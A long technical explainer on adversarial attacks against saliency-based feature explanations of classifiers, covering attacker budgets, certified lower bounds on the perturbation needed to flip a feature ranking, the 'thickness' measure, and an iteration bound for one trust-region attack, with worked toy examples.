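# How hard it is to attack a model's explanations: bounds on attack steps, certificates and real attackers

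## Feature rankings, attacks on them, and what "worst case" means

A feature attribution gives each input to a machine-learning model a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. These inputs, called features, may be the pixels of a medical scan or the entries on a loan application, and a doctor or loan officer may use the scores when the prediction alone is not enough. Researchers showed in 2017 that small changes to the inputs can reorder the scores without changing the prediction. Since then, they have tried to prove how far an attacker must change the inputs, how many steps an attack takes, and whether any attack can succeed within a given distance.

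There are dozens of attribution methods, and they often rank the features differently for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method rests on some assumption, such as the choice of a reference input to compare with the real one. So an attack means moving a ranking away from the one the same method gave before, whether or not that earlier ranking was true.

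The simplest method is the saliency map, the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the input. Each feature's entry in the gradient is a slope, the change in the score divided by a tiny change in that feature while the others stay fixed. This measures sensitivity, which is not quite the same as contribution, but the literature uses it for both.

*Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with six features, which we can read as a credit decision. The table shows the original saliency scores and two altered versions, labelled A and B here.

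| Feature | Original | Altered, A | Altered, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Income | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Education | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Spouse | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Age | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Race | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Distance from original | | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Original top 3 still in top 3 | | 67% | 100% |

An applicant would probably see only the top-k ranking, the k features with the highest scores. With k = 3, these are savings, income and education. A gap, written h, is the score of a top-k feature minus the score of a feature outside the top k. There are nine gaps here, and the smallest is 0.3, between education and spouse. A flip is a change of input that makes a gap negative. In version A, the gap between income and spouse goes from 0.4 to −0.4, so spouse replaces income in the explanation. Education and spouse tie at 0.7, which does not count as a flip. In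 version B, income overtakes savings, but both stay in the top three and no flip occurs.

Precision at k, or P@k, is the share of the original top-k features still in the top k after an attack. It is two thirds for A and 100% for B, yet A is slightly closer to the original in straight-line distance. The example, which Chen and colleagues use, supports their argument that distance between score lists is a poor measure of what a user would notice.

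### The attacker's problem

Write x for the input, δ for the change that the attacker makes to it, and I(x) for the explanation. The attacker wants to

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)) over all δ,

subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ, and with x + δ in the same predicted class as x.

Here D is some measure of how different two explanations are, and ρ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) posed the problem in this form in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. Chen and colleagues use nearly the same form but define the symbols differently.

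Ghorbani and colleagues measure δ by the largest change to any single feature, while Chen and colleagues use straight-line distance. The same limit ρ allows much larger changes under the first measure. For example, changing each of 1,024 features by ρ moves the input a straight-line distance of 32ρ.

The choice of D matters as much. Chen and colleagues ran two attacks on the same undefended models, one that reduced the sum of all the gaps and one that maximised the squared distance between the old and new scores. On the ADHD graph dataset, with 6,555 features and k = 50, P@k was 45.5% after the gap attack and 81.1% after the distance attack. Testing with the distance attack alone would have made the explanations look much steadier than they were.

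The condition on the prediction also has a weak form, which requires the attacker to keep only the winning class unchanged. The strong form requires the attacker to keep every class probability nearly constant, so that even a user who checks the model's confidence notices nothing.

### The first attacks

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit Ghorbani and colleagues (AAAI 2019) with the first adversarial attack on explanation methods. At each step, the attack computes which direction to move each pixel to increase D, moves each pixel a fixed amount that way, and pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond ρ. After 300 steps, it returns the image with the highest D among those whose label had not changed. In the top-k version, D is the negative of the combined score of the original top k features, so increasing D lowers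 those features' importance.

Ghorbani and colleagues tried this on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and the explanations changed drastically while the labels stayed the same. As a control, they shifted every pixel up or down at random by 8 units. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000, so much of these networks' fragility was present without an attacker. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than the saliency map, because the map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images and that sensitivity changes quickly from one to the other.

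Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the target explanation in advance. In one case they altered a picture of a dog until its explanation matched that of a cat, and in another until the explanation spelled out a sentence. They minimised the sum of the squared distance between the current and target explanations and the squared change in the network's output. They ran this on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, with 1,500 steps for five of the methods and 500 for the other. Every image kept its class, and the median change in output was around one thousandth. The sum contains no hard cap on the size of the perturbation, but they measured afterwards how much the images had changed and found them very similar to the originals.

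### Why a ranking can move at all

A flip requires the gradient to change as the input moves. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the model's score, describes how fast the gradient changes. After a small step δ in the input, the saliency map changes by roughly the Hessian times δ. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the Hessian of a linear model is zero. Its saliency map is therefore the same list of weights at every input, and no attacker can change it.

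They then consider the next simplest case, a weighted sum w·x passed through one curved function g, and show that each feature's score changes by the relative amount (w·δ)g″/g′. If an attacker shifts every feature by ρ in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ grows with the number of features, so they expect high-dimensional inputs to be fragile. But the relative change is the same for every feature, so the scores grow or shrink in proportion and their order stays the same. Logistic regression has this form, and its g′ never changes sign, so a lender who uses it has a saliency ranking that no perturbation can change, though the ranking is also the same for every applicant. The ranking can change only if the curvature affects features unequally, as it can in a network with hidden layers.

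If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by a distance r changes its value by at most L times r. A local Lipschitz constant guarantees this only within some radius of a given input. The model's score and its saliency map are different functions with different Lipschitz constants. The score's constant bounds the gradient, and the map's constant bounds the Hessian. A model may have stable predictions and a very unstable explanation, so the map's constant is the relevant one for whether feature rankings flip.

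Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. The score of such a network, before the final conversion to probabilities, is made of linear pieces joined at creases. The Hessian is zero within each piece, and the saliency map jumps at the creases, so the map has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attack that follows second derivatives also gets no signal within a piece, so both Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues computed their attacks on a copy of the network with softplus units, a smooth approximation of ReLU. They then confirmed that the altered images also worked on the original network.

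Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound for the rounded network, which uses softplus in place of ReLU. As the input moves along a surface of constant output, the direction of the gradient changes by at most a constant times β times the length of the path, where β sets how sharp the rounding is. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound grows without limit. Most guarantees about explanations also depend on smoothness, and a guarantee for a rounded network does not automatically apply to the ReLU network a company may be running.

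### Four budgets

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly divides capability into knowledge, constraints such as a perturbation budget, and computational effort. For attacks on explanations, it helps to split effort into the number of iterations and the number of queries, and to treat these as separate budgets alongside perturbation size and knowledge of the model. Only the perturbation size, ρ, appears in the attacker's problem above. The other three budgets determine how close a real attacker comes to solving it.

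For photographs, a small ρ is a proxy for a change people can't see. Carlini and colleagues warn that a suitable measure depends on the task, and that for yes-or-no features it may make more sense to count how many changed. A loan application mixes numerical features with yes-or-no ones such as marital status, where a shift of 0.1 has no meaning.

An iteration is one update of the input by an attack algorithm. In Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, each iteration moved a pixel by half a unit, so a pixel could reach the limit of 8 within 16 iterations, and the attack used the rest of its 300 iterations to search within that limit. The computation per iteration depends on the explanation method under attack. Integrated gradients, one of the methods they attacked, averages gradients along a line from a reference image to the input. They used 100 gradients, so an iteration against it takes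 on the order of 100 times as much computation as one against a plain saliency map.

A limit on iterations probably doesn't protect anyone. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, consider it meaningless to cap an attacker's computing power at, say, several thousand iterations. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes a second. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

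A query is one request to the model for a prediction or an explanation. Whoever runs the service can count queries, charge for them and block them. A white-box attacker, who has the model's weights and gradients, can work offline without sending any queries, while a black-box attacker has to rely on them. For attacks on predictions, Carlini and colleagues report that white-box methods generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations on common image benchmarks, while black-box methods often take orders of magnitude more queries, sometimes over 100,000.

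*SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), separates what an attacker knows about a model from what its interface returns. A service can hide its weights and still return the gradient with every answer, which makes both "black-box" and "white-box" misleading labels. The survey reviews work by Milli and others in which a single gradient query was enough to recover all the weights of a linear model. Ten gradient queries produced a copy of a small image classifier with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries when using labels alone. An attacker can therefore use queries to copy a model, then run the attack's iterations locally on the copy. An attacker who owns the model can instead retrain it to give whatever explanations they want, which is another of the attack types that Baniecki and Biecek list.

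### Three meanings of "worst case"

For one model and one applicant, the worst case over perturbations is the most damaging δ that the budget allows. Carlini and colleagues note that it is usually intractable to compute exactly, so in practice people bound it from two sides. A successful attack gives an upper bound on robustness, because the smallest successful perturbation can be no larger than the one the attack used. A certificate, meaning a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius succeeds, gives a lower bound. Both bounds apply only to that model and applicant, so a certificate for one applicant guarantees nothing about another.

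Optimisation theorists usually use "worst case" differently, to mean the hardest function in a mathematical class. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) considers all functions whose gradient has Lipschitz constant L and whose starting value is at most Δ above the minimum. For any of these functions, gradient descent needs at most 2LΔ/ε² iterations to reach an approximate critical point, where the gradient's norm is at most ε and no small step lowers the objective appreciably. With L = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 20,000 iterations. But the function ½x² is also in this class, and gradient descent with the standard step size 1/L minimises it in one iteration. Similarly, a trained network is only one member of the class a theorem covers, and it may be much easier than the worst case.

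A defender who does not know the attacker has to reckon with the best algorithm that anyone could devise, and this gives a worst case over attack algorithms. Carmon and colleagues put it together with the worst case over functions in one formula:

inf over algorithms A of sup over functions f of T(A, f),

where T(A, f) is the number of queries that A needs on f. In words: pick the best algorithm, then confront it with the function that suits it least. The guarantee for gradient descent bounds this quantity from above. Carmon and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, up to a constant factor, which holds even for algorithms that use randomness and receive every derivative at each point they query. The order of the choices is important. For any algorithm there is some function on which it is slow, and that function may be different for each algorithm.

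A figure of 1,000 iterations therefore means different things as an upper bound and as a lower bound on effort. As an upper bound, it means that a particular attack flips a pair of features in the lender's model within 1,000 iterations, though it may well need only three. As a lower bound, it means that no attack can flip a pair in fewer than 1,000, and only this would reassure the lender. The step bound that Chen and colleagues offer as a measure of robustness is an upper bound for one particular algorithm.

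The lender's sentence is false if any perturbation within the budget flips a pair in the lender's model. Someone who has already found that perturbation can write an algorithm that outputs it on the first step, and "no attack" includes that algorithm. A lower bound on steps therefore has to cover a whole class of models or rule out some algorithms. Carmon and colleagues rule out some algorithms in part of their proof, where they construct a single function on which every algorithm is slow if it leaves a coordinate alone until some derivative shows that the coordinate matters. A lower bound on distance needs neither restriction, because if no perturbation within ρ flips a pair, no algorithm can output one that does, even from memory.

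## How far an input must move before a ranking can flip

To flip the ranking of two features, an attacker must move the input far enough to close the gap between their importance scores. Chen and colleagues put a lower limit on that distance by adapting a proof from Hein and Andriushchenko (2017). That earlier paper, *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, limits how far an input must move before a classifier picks a different class. Its proof divides the winning class's lead over each rival by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink nearby. For example, a lead of 2 that shrinks by at most 5 per unit of distance cannot be closed by a move shorter than 0.4.

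For rankings, the gap between two features' scores takes the place of the lead between two classes. Row i of the Hessian, Hᵢ, lists how fast feature i's score changes as each input moves, so the gap between features i and j changes at the rate Hᵢ − Hⱼ.

### The proof

Suppose the attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. Along the straight line between them, the gap changes by

h(x + δ) − h(x) = ∫₀¹ (Hᵢ − Hⱼ)(x + tδ) · δ dt,

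where t runs from 0 at the original input to 1 at the altered one. The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Let M be the greatest length that Hᵢ − Hⱼ reaches at any input within distance R of x. A perturbation no longer than R then lowers the gap by at most M‖δ‖. A flip requires the gap to fall by more than its starting value h(x), so the attacker has to move further than h(x)/M.

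Every pair of features has its own gap and its own M, and the pair with the smallest ratio sets the limit. Because M covers only inputs within R of x, the guarantee also stops at R:

no pair flips while ‖δ‖ ≤ min{R, smallest h(x)/M over all pairs}.

We call the right-hand side the safe radius. Because it is a lower bound on distance, it holds for any attack method and for random noise.

Chen and colleagues state the result for every pair of features in the ranking, but a top-k explanation needs only the pairs with one feature inside the top k and one outside. On the ADHD dataset, with 6,555 features and k = 50, that is 325,250 pairs out of about 21.5 million. Dropping the other pairs can only increase the safe radius. If they are kept, a tie between any two unimportant features gives a gap of zero, which makes the safe radius zero and therefore useless.

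### Two features

Take a model with two inputs and the score

f = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.75x₁² − 0.75x₂²,

and suppose that x₁ is income and x₂ is savings, both measured from one applicant's present values. The applicant sits at the origin. The saliency scores are 1 + 1.5x₁ for income and 0.4 − 1.5x₂ for savings, so at the origin they are 1 and 0.4. With k = 1, the explanation names income, and the gap is 0.6.

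The Hessian rows are (1.5, 0) and (0, −1.5). Their difference, (1.5, 1.5), has length 2.12 at every input, so the safe radius is 0.6/2.12, or 0.283.

In this case the bound is exact. The gap is 0.6 + 1.5(x₁ + x₂), which reaches zero where x₁ + x₂ = −0.4. The nearest such input is (−0.2, −0.2), at a distance of 0.283, and moving any further in the same direction flips the pair. If one unit stands for $10,000, the pair flips when income and savings each fall by just over $2,000. Hein and Andriushchenko show that their guarantee is exact for linear classifiers. The same holds for rankings in a quadratic model like this one, because its gaps are linear in the input.

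The theorem also allows other measures of distance. If the budget limits the largest change to any single feature, the length of Hᵢ − Hⱼ is replaced by the sum of its absolute entries. That sum is 3 here, so the safe radius is 0.2, which again matches the flip at (−0.2, −0.2).

### Which inputs the maximum covers

The proposition in Chen and colleagues' main text takes a maximum over x′ without specifying the region for x′. Their appendix defines the region as a ball centred on x′, which cannot be right because x′ is the point that varies. The ball has to be centred on the original input x, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem, and the guarantee also needs that theorem's cap at R.

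This matters in a second model, where a cubic term replaces the squared ones and f = x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 5x₁³. The scores at the origin are still 1 and 0.4, and the Hessian there is zero, so a defender who looked only at the origin would compute an infinite safe radius. But income's score is 1 − 15x₁², so the ranking flips once x₁ moves more than 0.2 in either direction.

Within distance R of the origin, the length of H₁ − H₂ reaches 30R, so the ratio is 0.6/(30R), or 0.02/R. At R = 0.1 the ratio is 0.2, but the cap of R reduces the guarantee to 0.1. At R = 0.2 the ratio is 0.1, so the guarantee is again 0.1. The best choice is R = 0.141, where the ratio equals the cap, which gives a safe radius of 0.141. The true distance is 0.2, so the guarantee is valid but about 30% too short.

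Taking the maximum over all possible inputs would remove the need for a cap, but it usually gives a much smaller safe radius. For the cubic model, that maximum is infinite and the safe radius is zero. Hein and Andriushchenko make a similar point about predictions. A good classifier is nearly flat within each class and changes sharply at the borders, so a global maximum reflects the borders even for an input far from any of them. In their experiments, the local bounds on the rate of change were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

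### Networks with creases

The proof needs a saliency map that changes smoothly, but the saliency map of a ReLU network jumps. An example is f = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + max(0, x₂ − 0.01). At the origin, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.5. Once x₂ passes 0.01, its score jumps to 1.5 and the ranking flips. The Hessian is zero everywhere except at x₂ = 0.01, where it doesn't exist, so a formula that uses only Hessians would miss the flip.

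*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extends Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee to ReLU classifiers. The extension needs only a finite Lipschitz constant, but a ReLU network's saliency map doesn't have one, even though its score does, so the same extension doesn't work for rankings. If the explanation uses the score before it is converted to a probability, there is a weaker guarantee that no pair can flip before the input reaches the nearest crease. That distance is 0.01 in the example, and it may be tiny in a large network with many creases.

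Chen and colleagues' undefended models use ReLU, so the proposition does not cover them. Chen and colleagues take the gradient of the class probability, which curves slightly within each of the network's linear pieces, but the gradient still jumps at the boundaries between pieces.

### Why the maximum is hard to compute

For a smooth network, the defender still has to find M. Overestimating M gives a safe radius that is smaller than necessary but still valid, whereas underestimating it gives a false guarantee. Sampling inputs near x and taking the largest Hessian difference among them can only underestimate M, so it cannot prove that a ranking is safe.

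Exact computation is already hard for first derivatives. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) proves that computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with a single hidden layer is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every such network unless P = NP. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) shows that even a good approximation of the local constant cannot be computed in polynomial time if the exponential time hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time.

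In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) asked whether the problem becomes easier when the network has few inputs. Assuming the same conjecture, they found that checking the network's linear pieces one by one is essentially the best general method. A network with 10 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units can have about 19 trillion pieces.

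These theorems do not prove that M is hard to find for the lender's model, because they concern the slopes of ReLU networks in the worst case, and M concerns the second derivatives of one smooth network. But they give little hope of a general method for finding M exactly. In practice, researchers compute upper bounds on it.

With one hidden layer, this is straightforward. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, write the Hessian of such a network as a sum over its hidden units. If unit u has input weights wᵤ and output weight vᵤ, and c is the largest second derivative of the activation function in absolute value, it follows that

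M ≤ c · Σᵤ |vᵤ| · |wᵤᵢ − wᵤⱼ| · ‖wᵤ‖.

For the tanh activation, c is about 0.77. A unit that weights features i and j equally adds nothing to the sum, because it raises or lowers both scores together.

For deeper networks, Sharifi and Fazlyab compute only a bound γ on the overall size of the Hessian, meaning the most it can stretch any vector. The difference Hᵢ − Hⱼ is the Hessian applied to a vector with 1 in place i, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so M is at most √2γ for every pair. The defender then needs one number instead of 325,250, and the safe radius is the smallest gap divided by √2γ, still capped at the radius of the ball for which γ holds. In the two-feature example γ is 1.5, which gives 0.283 again. In general this single bound is looser than separate bounds for each pair, and Sharifi and Fazlyab call their bounds for deeper networks potentially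 conservative.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), bound a related quantity, the anchored Lipschitz constant. An ordinary Lipschitz constant for the saliency map has to hold between any two inputs, while the anchored one only has to hold between a fixed input x and every other input. This is the comparison that matters to a user, because an attack always starts from the explanation the user would otherwise have seen. Dividing the smallest gap by √2 times the anchored constant gives a safe radius that needs no cap.

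The defender can tighten a loose bound with branch and bound, which splits the region around x into smaller boxes and bounds each one separately, but the computation needed grows quickly. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) applied it to a network that steers a simulated quadrotor, with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. Bounding the positions the quadrotor could reach over ten time steps took about 120,000 branches at a tolerance of 0.01 and 435,000 at 0.001, compared with 908,000 and 1.6 million for an earlier method. The quantity being maximised there was the network's output, which involves no second derivatives, and the ADHD model has over a thousand times as many inputs. Some certificates avoid the maximisation by computing the explanation from many noisy copies of the input, as in *Pixel-level Certified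 Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

### From distance to steps

A safe radius gives a lower bound on the number of steps. If no step is longer than s, then N steps move the input at most Ns from its starting point, so a flip at distance r takes at least r/s steps. In the two-feature example, an attacker needs at least 29 steps when moving 0.01 at a time and one when moving 0.3 at a time.

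This bound requires a limit s on step length, because otherwise the attacker could jump straight to a known perturbation. But the attacker chooses s. A lender sees only the finished application, so it can't limit how much each draft differed from the one before. Halving s doubles the guaranteed number of steps without making the explanation any safer.

Real attacks do take small steps, because the best direction changes as the input moves through a curved model and a long step may overshoot. So the arithmetic may describe a particular attack quite well, but it doesn't limit an attacker who can use a different one. The distance of 0.283 applies to either attack, but it reassures the lender only if applicants can't shift their data that far unnoticed.

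### When the score must stay the same

Moving to (−0.2, −0.2) lowers the model's score by 0.28. This drop matters under the strong form of the condition on the prediction, which also limits how much the model's confidence can change. Chen and colleagues include such a limit in their analysis of attack steps, but not in the proposition about distance.

The effect of such a limit is easier to see if we rewrite the score as

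f + 0.28 = (x₁ + x₂ + 0.4) · (0.7 + 0.75(x₁ − x₂)).

The first factor is the gap divided by 1.5, so it is negative when the ranking flips. If the score must change by less than 0.28, the left side stays positive, so the two factors must have the same sign. Both are positive at the origin, so both must be negative at any allowed input where the ranking has flipped. An input that moves gradually from the origin to such a point must pass through a point where a factor is zero. The score has fallen by exactly 0.28 there, which breaks the limit. The allowed inputs therefore form two separate regions, and all the flips are in the region that does not contain the origin.

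| Limit on the change in score | Distance to nearest flip | Shortest jump between the regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | One region only |
| Just under 0.28 | 0.72 | Almost 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| 0 (score fixed) | 1.30 | 1.22 |

With the score fixed, the nearest flip is at about (−1.28, 0.18), more than four times as far away as the safe radius of 0.283. That radius is still a valid guarantee, because a limit on the score only takes options away from the attacker, but it greatly understates how far the input must move before the ranking can flip.

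Hein and Andriushchenko handle restrictions such as pixels having to lie between 0 and 1 by taking the maximum only over inputs that satisfy them. This works because every image on the straight line between two valid images is also valid. It fails for a limit on the score because the line from the origin to (−1.28, 0.18) passes outside the allowed region.

A search that takes small steps and keeps the score within the limit at each one will never find the flip, however long it runs. Chen and colleagues bound the number of iterations for a trust-region attack that stays close to such a limit throughout. If a search like this fails, the lender still can't conclude that the ranking is safe. Only the final application has to have the right score, so another attacker can let the score drift along the way and restore it at the end. Such a route exists, and it takes at least 130 steps of 0.01.

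The same geometry limits where the theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues applies. The theorem bounds the change in an explanation by the length of a path along a surface of constant output, and it requires the part of that surface near the input to be in one piece. In the two-feature example, the inputs with the same score as the applicant lie on a curve with two branches. The ranking stays the same along the applicant's branch and is flipped everywhere on the other. Any neighbourhood large enough to contain a flip includes parts of both branches, so the theorem does not apply there.

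### Thickness

A defender might want to train a model to have a large safe radius. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, an earlier version of the same work, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) report that training on the ratio of gap to Hessian difference hardly converges. They attribute this to the second derivatives in the denominator and use a quantity called thickness instead.

To compute the thickness of a pair, draw a perturbed input x′ from some distribution around x, average the gap along the straight line from x to x′, and then average the result over many draws:

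Θ = average over x′ of ∫₀¹ h((1 − t)x + tx′) dt.

The distribution may be random noise or the output of an attack. Top-k thickness is the mean of Θ over all pairs with one feature inside the top k and one outside. The 2022 version first defines thickness differently, as the share of each line on which the original order holds. Because each point counts as either in order or out of order, this share gives an algorithm no gradient to train on, so Chen and colleagues switch to the average gap.

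Estimating thickness directly means computing gradients at many points on many lines for every training example. Chen and colleagues avoid this with two bounds. If every x′ lies within ρ of x, they state that

h(x) − ½ρ‖Hᵢ(x) − Hⱼ(x)‖ ≤ Θ ≤ h(x) + ρ(Lᵢ + Lⱼ),

where Lᵢ is the greatest length of Hᵢ within distance ρ of x. In the two-feature example with ρ = 0.4, thickness lies between about 0.18 and 1.8. The lower bound is the useful one for training, since it involves only the original input. Their training method accordingly rewards large gaps and penalises a large Hessian at each training example, at the cost of two extra backward passes through the network.

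The upper bound follows from the mean value theorem. The average gap along a line equals the gap at some point on the line, and at that point neither score can have moved by more than ρ times its own L. For the lower bound, Chen and colleagues assume that the gap changes along the whole line at the same rate as at x. The change then grows steadily from zero, so its average is half its final value, which gives the factor of ½. This assumption holds for a quadratic model, but it is a first-order approximation for other models, so the "bound" can fail for them.

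The formula fails for the cubic model. The Hessian at the origin is zero, so the formula gives a lower bound of 0.6 for every ρ. But if x′ lies 0.4 from the origin in either direction along the income axis, the gap averages −0.2 between the origin and x′.

The missing ingredient is a limit on how fast the Hessian itself changes. Entesari and Fazlyab developed what they believe is the first practical method for computing one for neural networks. They use it to bound a network's outputs, but it also repairs the bound on thickness. If K is a Lipschitz constant for Hᵢ − Hⱼ near x, subtracting a further Kρ²/6 makes the lower bound rigorous. In the cubic model K is 30, and the corrected bound at ρ = 0.4 is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which is exactly the average found above. The same constant also improves the safe radius. No flip can occur within distance r as long as

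r‖Hᵢ(x) − Hⱼ(x)‖ + ½Kr² ≤ h(x),

and for the cubic model this gives the true distance of 0.2 instead of 0.141.

Even a rigorous, positive lower bound on thickness doesn't rule out a flip, because thickness averages the gap along a path. In the two-feature example, where the bound is exact for the worst direction, the pair flips at a distance of 0.283, but the bound is still 0.18 at ρ = 0.4. Over that distance in the worst direction, the gap falls steadily from 0.6 to −0.25, so its average is still positive. For any pair in a quadratic model, the bound stays above zero until ρ is twice the distance to the flip.

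Averaging over directions hides even more. Suppose x′ is equally likely to lie anywhere on the circle of radius 0.4 around the applicant. The thickness is then 0.6, the same as with no perturbation, because every direction that lowers the gap has an opposite that raises it by the same amount. The version based on shares is about 95%. Yet a quarter of all directions lead to a flip, and an attacker needs only one. Top-k thickness also averages over pairs, so on the ADHD data a single flipped pair counts for one part in 325,250, even though it is enough to change the list a user sees.

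## An upper bound on the steps of one attack algorithm

An attacker usually doesn't know in advance which pair of features will flip most easily. Chen and colleagues designed an attack that works on all the pairs at once, and they give an upper bound on the number of iterations it takes. Let h_up be the highest value that any gap can take within the attacker's limits, and h_low the lowest. If the attack has not flipped a pair by then, it reaches an approximate critical point in at most

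(h_up − h_low) · κ/ε²

iterations, rounded up. Here ε is the tolerance, and κ is a constant that depends on how sharply the model curves and on the attack's settings. Cutting ε to a tenth raises the bound a hundredfold.

The proof adapts an argument from *On the complexity of finding first-order critical points in constrained nonlinear optimization* (Cartis, Gould and Toint, 2014). That argument was for minimising a single function, and its step count works for a single gap. The extension to many gaps is flawed, but a change to the algorithm fixes it.

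### Separate gaps instead of a sum

For the top k of n features, there are m = k(n − k) gaps that an attacker could make negative. COMPAS, a tabular dataset about criminal defendants, has 16 features, so k = 8 gives 64 gaps. The obvious way to attack the gaps together is to minimise their sum, which Chen and colleagues do in their experiments. However, they consider the sum unsuitable for theory because an attack can reach a stationary point, where the sum's gradient is zero, without flipping any pair.

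A model with three features shows how badly this can go. Let the score be

f = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.5(x₂ − x₃)².

The saliency scores are 1 for x₁, 0.5 + (x₂ − x₃) for x₂, and 0.5 − (x₂ − x₃) for x₃. With k = 1, the explanation at the origin is x₁, and its score exceeds those of x₂ and x₃ by 0.5 − (x₂ − x₃) and 0.5 + (x₂ − x₃). These two gaps sum to 1 at every input, so the gradient of the sum is zero everywhere and an attack on the sum never takes a step. Yet raising x₂ by just over 0.25 and lowering x₃ by the same amount lifts the score of x₂ above that of x₁.

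Chen and colleagues keep the gaps as separate objectives and count the iterations until any pair flips. They object to targeting a single pair because the attacker can't tell beforehand which pair is easiest, and because lowering one gap may raise another, as it does here.

### The algorithm for one gap

It is easier to start with a single gap h, which is the case that Cartis and colleagues analysed. Write v(x) for the amount by which an input x exceeds the attacker's limits, such as the perturbation budget. It is zero at the original input. The algorithm sets a target slightly below the present gap,

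t = h(x) + v(x) − ε,

and then tries to reach the target while staying within the limits. To measure progress it uses a merit function, which adds the excess over the limits to the distance from the target:

φ(x, t) = v(x) + |h(x) − t|.

Right after the algorithm sets a target, φ equals ε, because the gap is then ε − v(x) above the target. Cartis and colleagues write the rule for new targets as two cases, but both reduce to the formula above.

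The algorithm is a trust-region method, which replaces a complicated function with a simple model and relies on the model only within some radius Δ. Each iteration goes as follows.

1. Replace the gap and the constraints by their linear approximations at the present input. This turns φ into a simpler function, the linear model.
2. Find the step, no longer than Δ, that lowers the linear model most.
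3. Divide the actual fall in φ by the fall that the model predicted. If the ratio is at least η, accept the step and set a new target. Otherwise stay put and multiply Δ by γ.

η and γ are constants between 0 and 1, and the radius never increases. Before each iteration, the algorithm computes χ, the largest possible decrease in the linear model within a distance of 1. It stops when χ drops below ε, because no small move is then expected to make much progress.

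We can run the algorithm on the two-feature example with income and savings, where the gap starts at 0.6 and the nearest flip is 0.283 away. Suppose the only limit is a budget of 0.4, and ε is 0.01. The gap is linear in the input, so the model predicts it perfectly and the algorithm accepts every step. Each step reaches its target and lowers the gap by exactly 0.01. After 60 steps the gap is zero, and the 61st step flips the pair. If the algorithm always takes the shortest step that reaches the target, each step is 0.0047 long and the path leads straight to the nearest flip.

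An attacker that took larger steps could flip this pair in one, but this algorithm always sets its target at most ε below the current gap. Cartis and colleagues accept that this probably makes their method "extremely inefficient in practice", but they designed it so that they could prove a bound.

### Counting the steps

The count depends on L_g, the Lipschitz constant of the gap's gradient, and L_J, the Lipschitz constant of the constraints' Jacobian (the matrix of their first derivatives). Over a step of length Δ, the linear model's error in φ is at most (L_g + ½L_J)Δ².

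While the search is running, χ is at least ε, so some move of length 1 or less would lower the model by at least ε. The model is convex. Going a fraction Δ of the way along that move therefore lowers it by at least Δε, and the best step within the radius does at least as well. The error is then at most (L_g + ½L_J)Δ/ε as a share of the predicted fall. Once

Δ ≤ (1 − η)ε/(L_g + ½L_J),

that share is at most 1 − η, so the actual fall is at least η times the predicted one and the algorithm accepts the step. From then on the radius stays where it is. The last cut may have taken it below this threshold by a factor of γ, but no further, which gives the radius a floor.

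Each accepted step lowers φ by at least η times ε times the radius. Putting in the floor for the radius gives a guaranteed fall of κ₂ε², where

κ₂ = η · min{Δ₁, (1 − η)γ/(L_g + ½L_J)}

and Δ₁ is the initial radius. The algorithm then sets a new target that brings φ back up to ε, and to do so it has to lower the target by at least as much as φ fell. Since t + ε equals h + v, the sum of gap and excess also falls by at least κ₂ε² per accepted step. The excess starts at zero and can't be negative, so after i accepted steps

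h(x) ≤ h(x₀) − i · κ₂ε²,

where x₀ is the original input. The gap can't go below h_low, so the search has to stop at some point. Chen and colleagues' version allows at most (h_up − h_low + ε)/(κ₂ε²) accepted steps. The rejected steps add little, since each one shrinks the radius and the radius has a floor.

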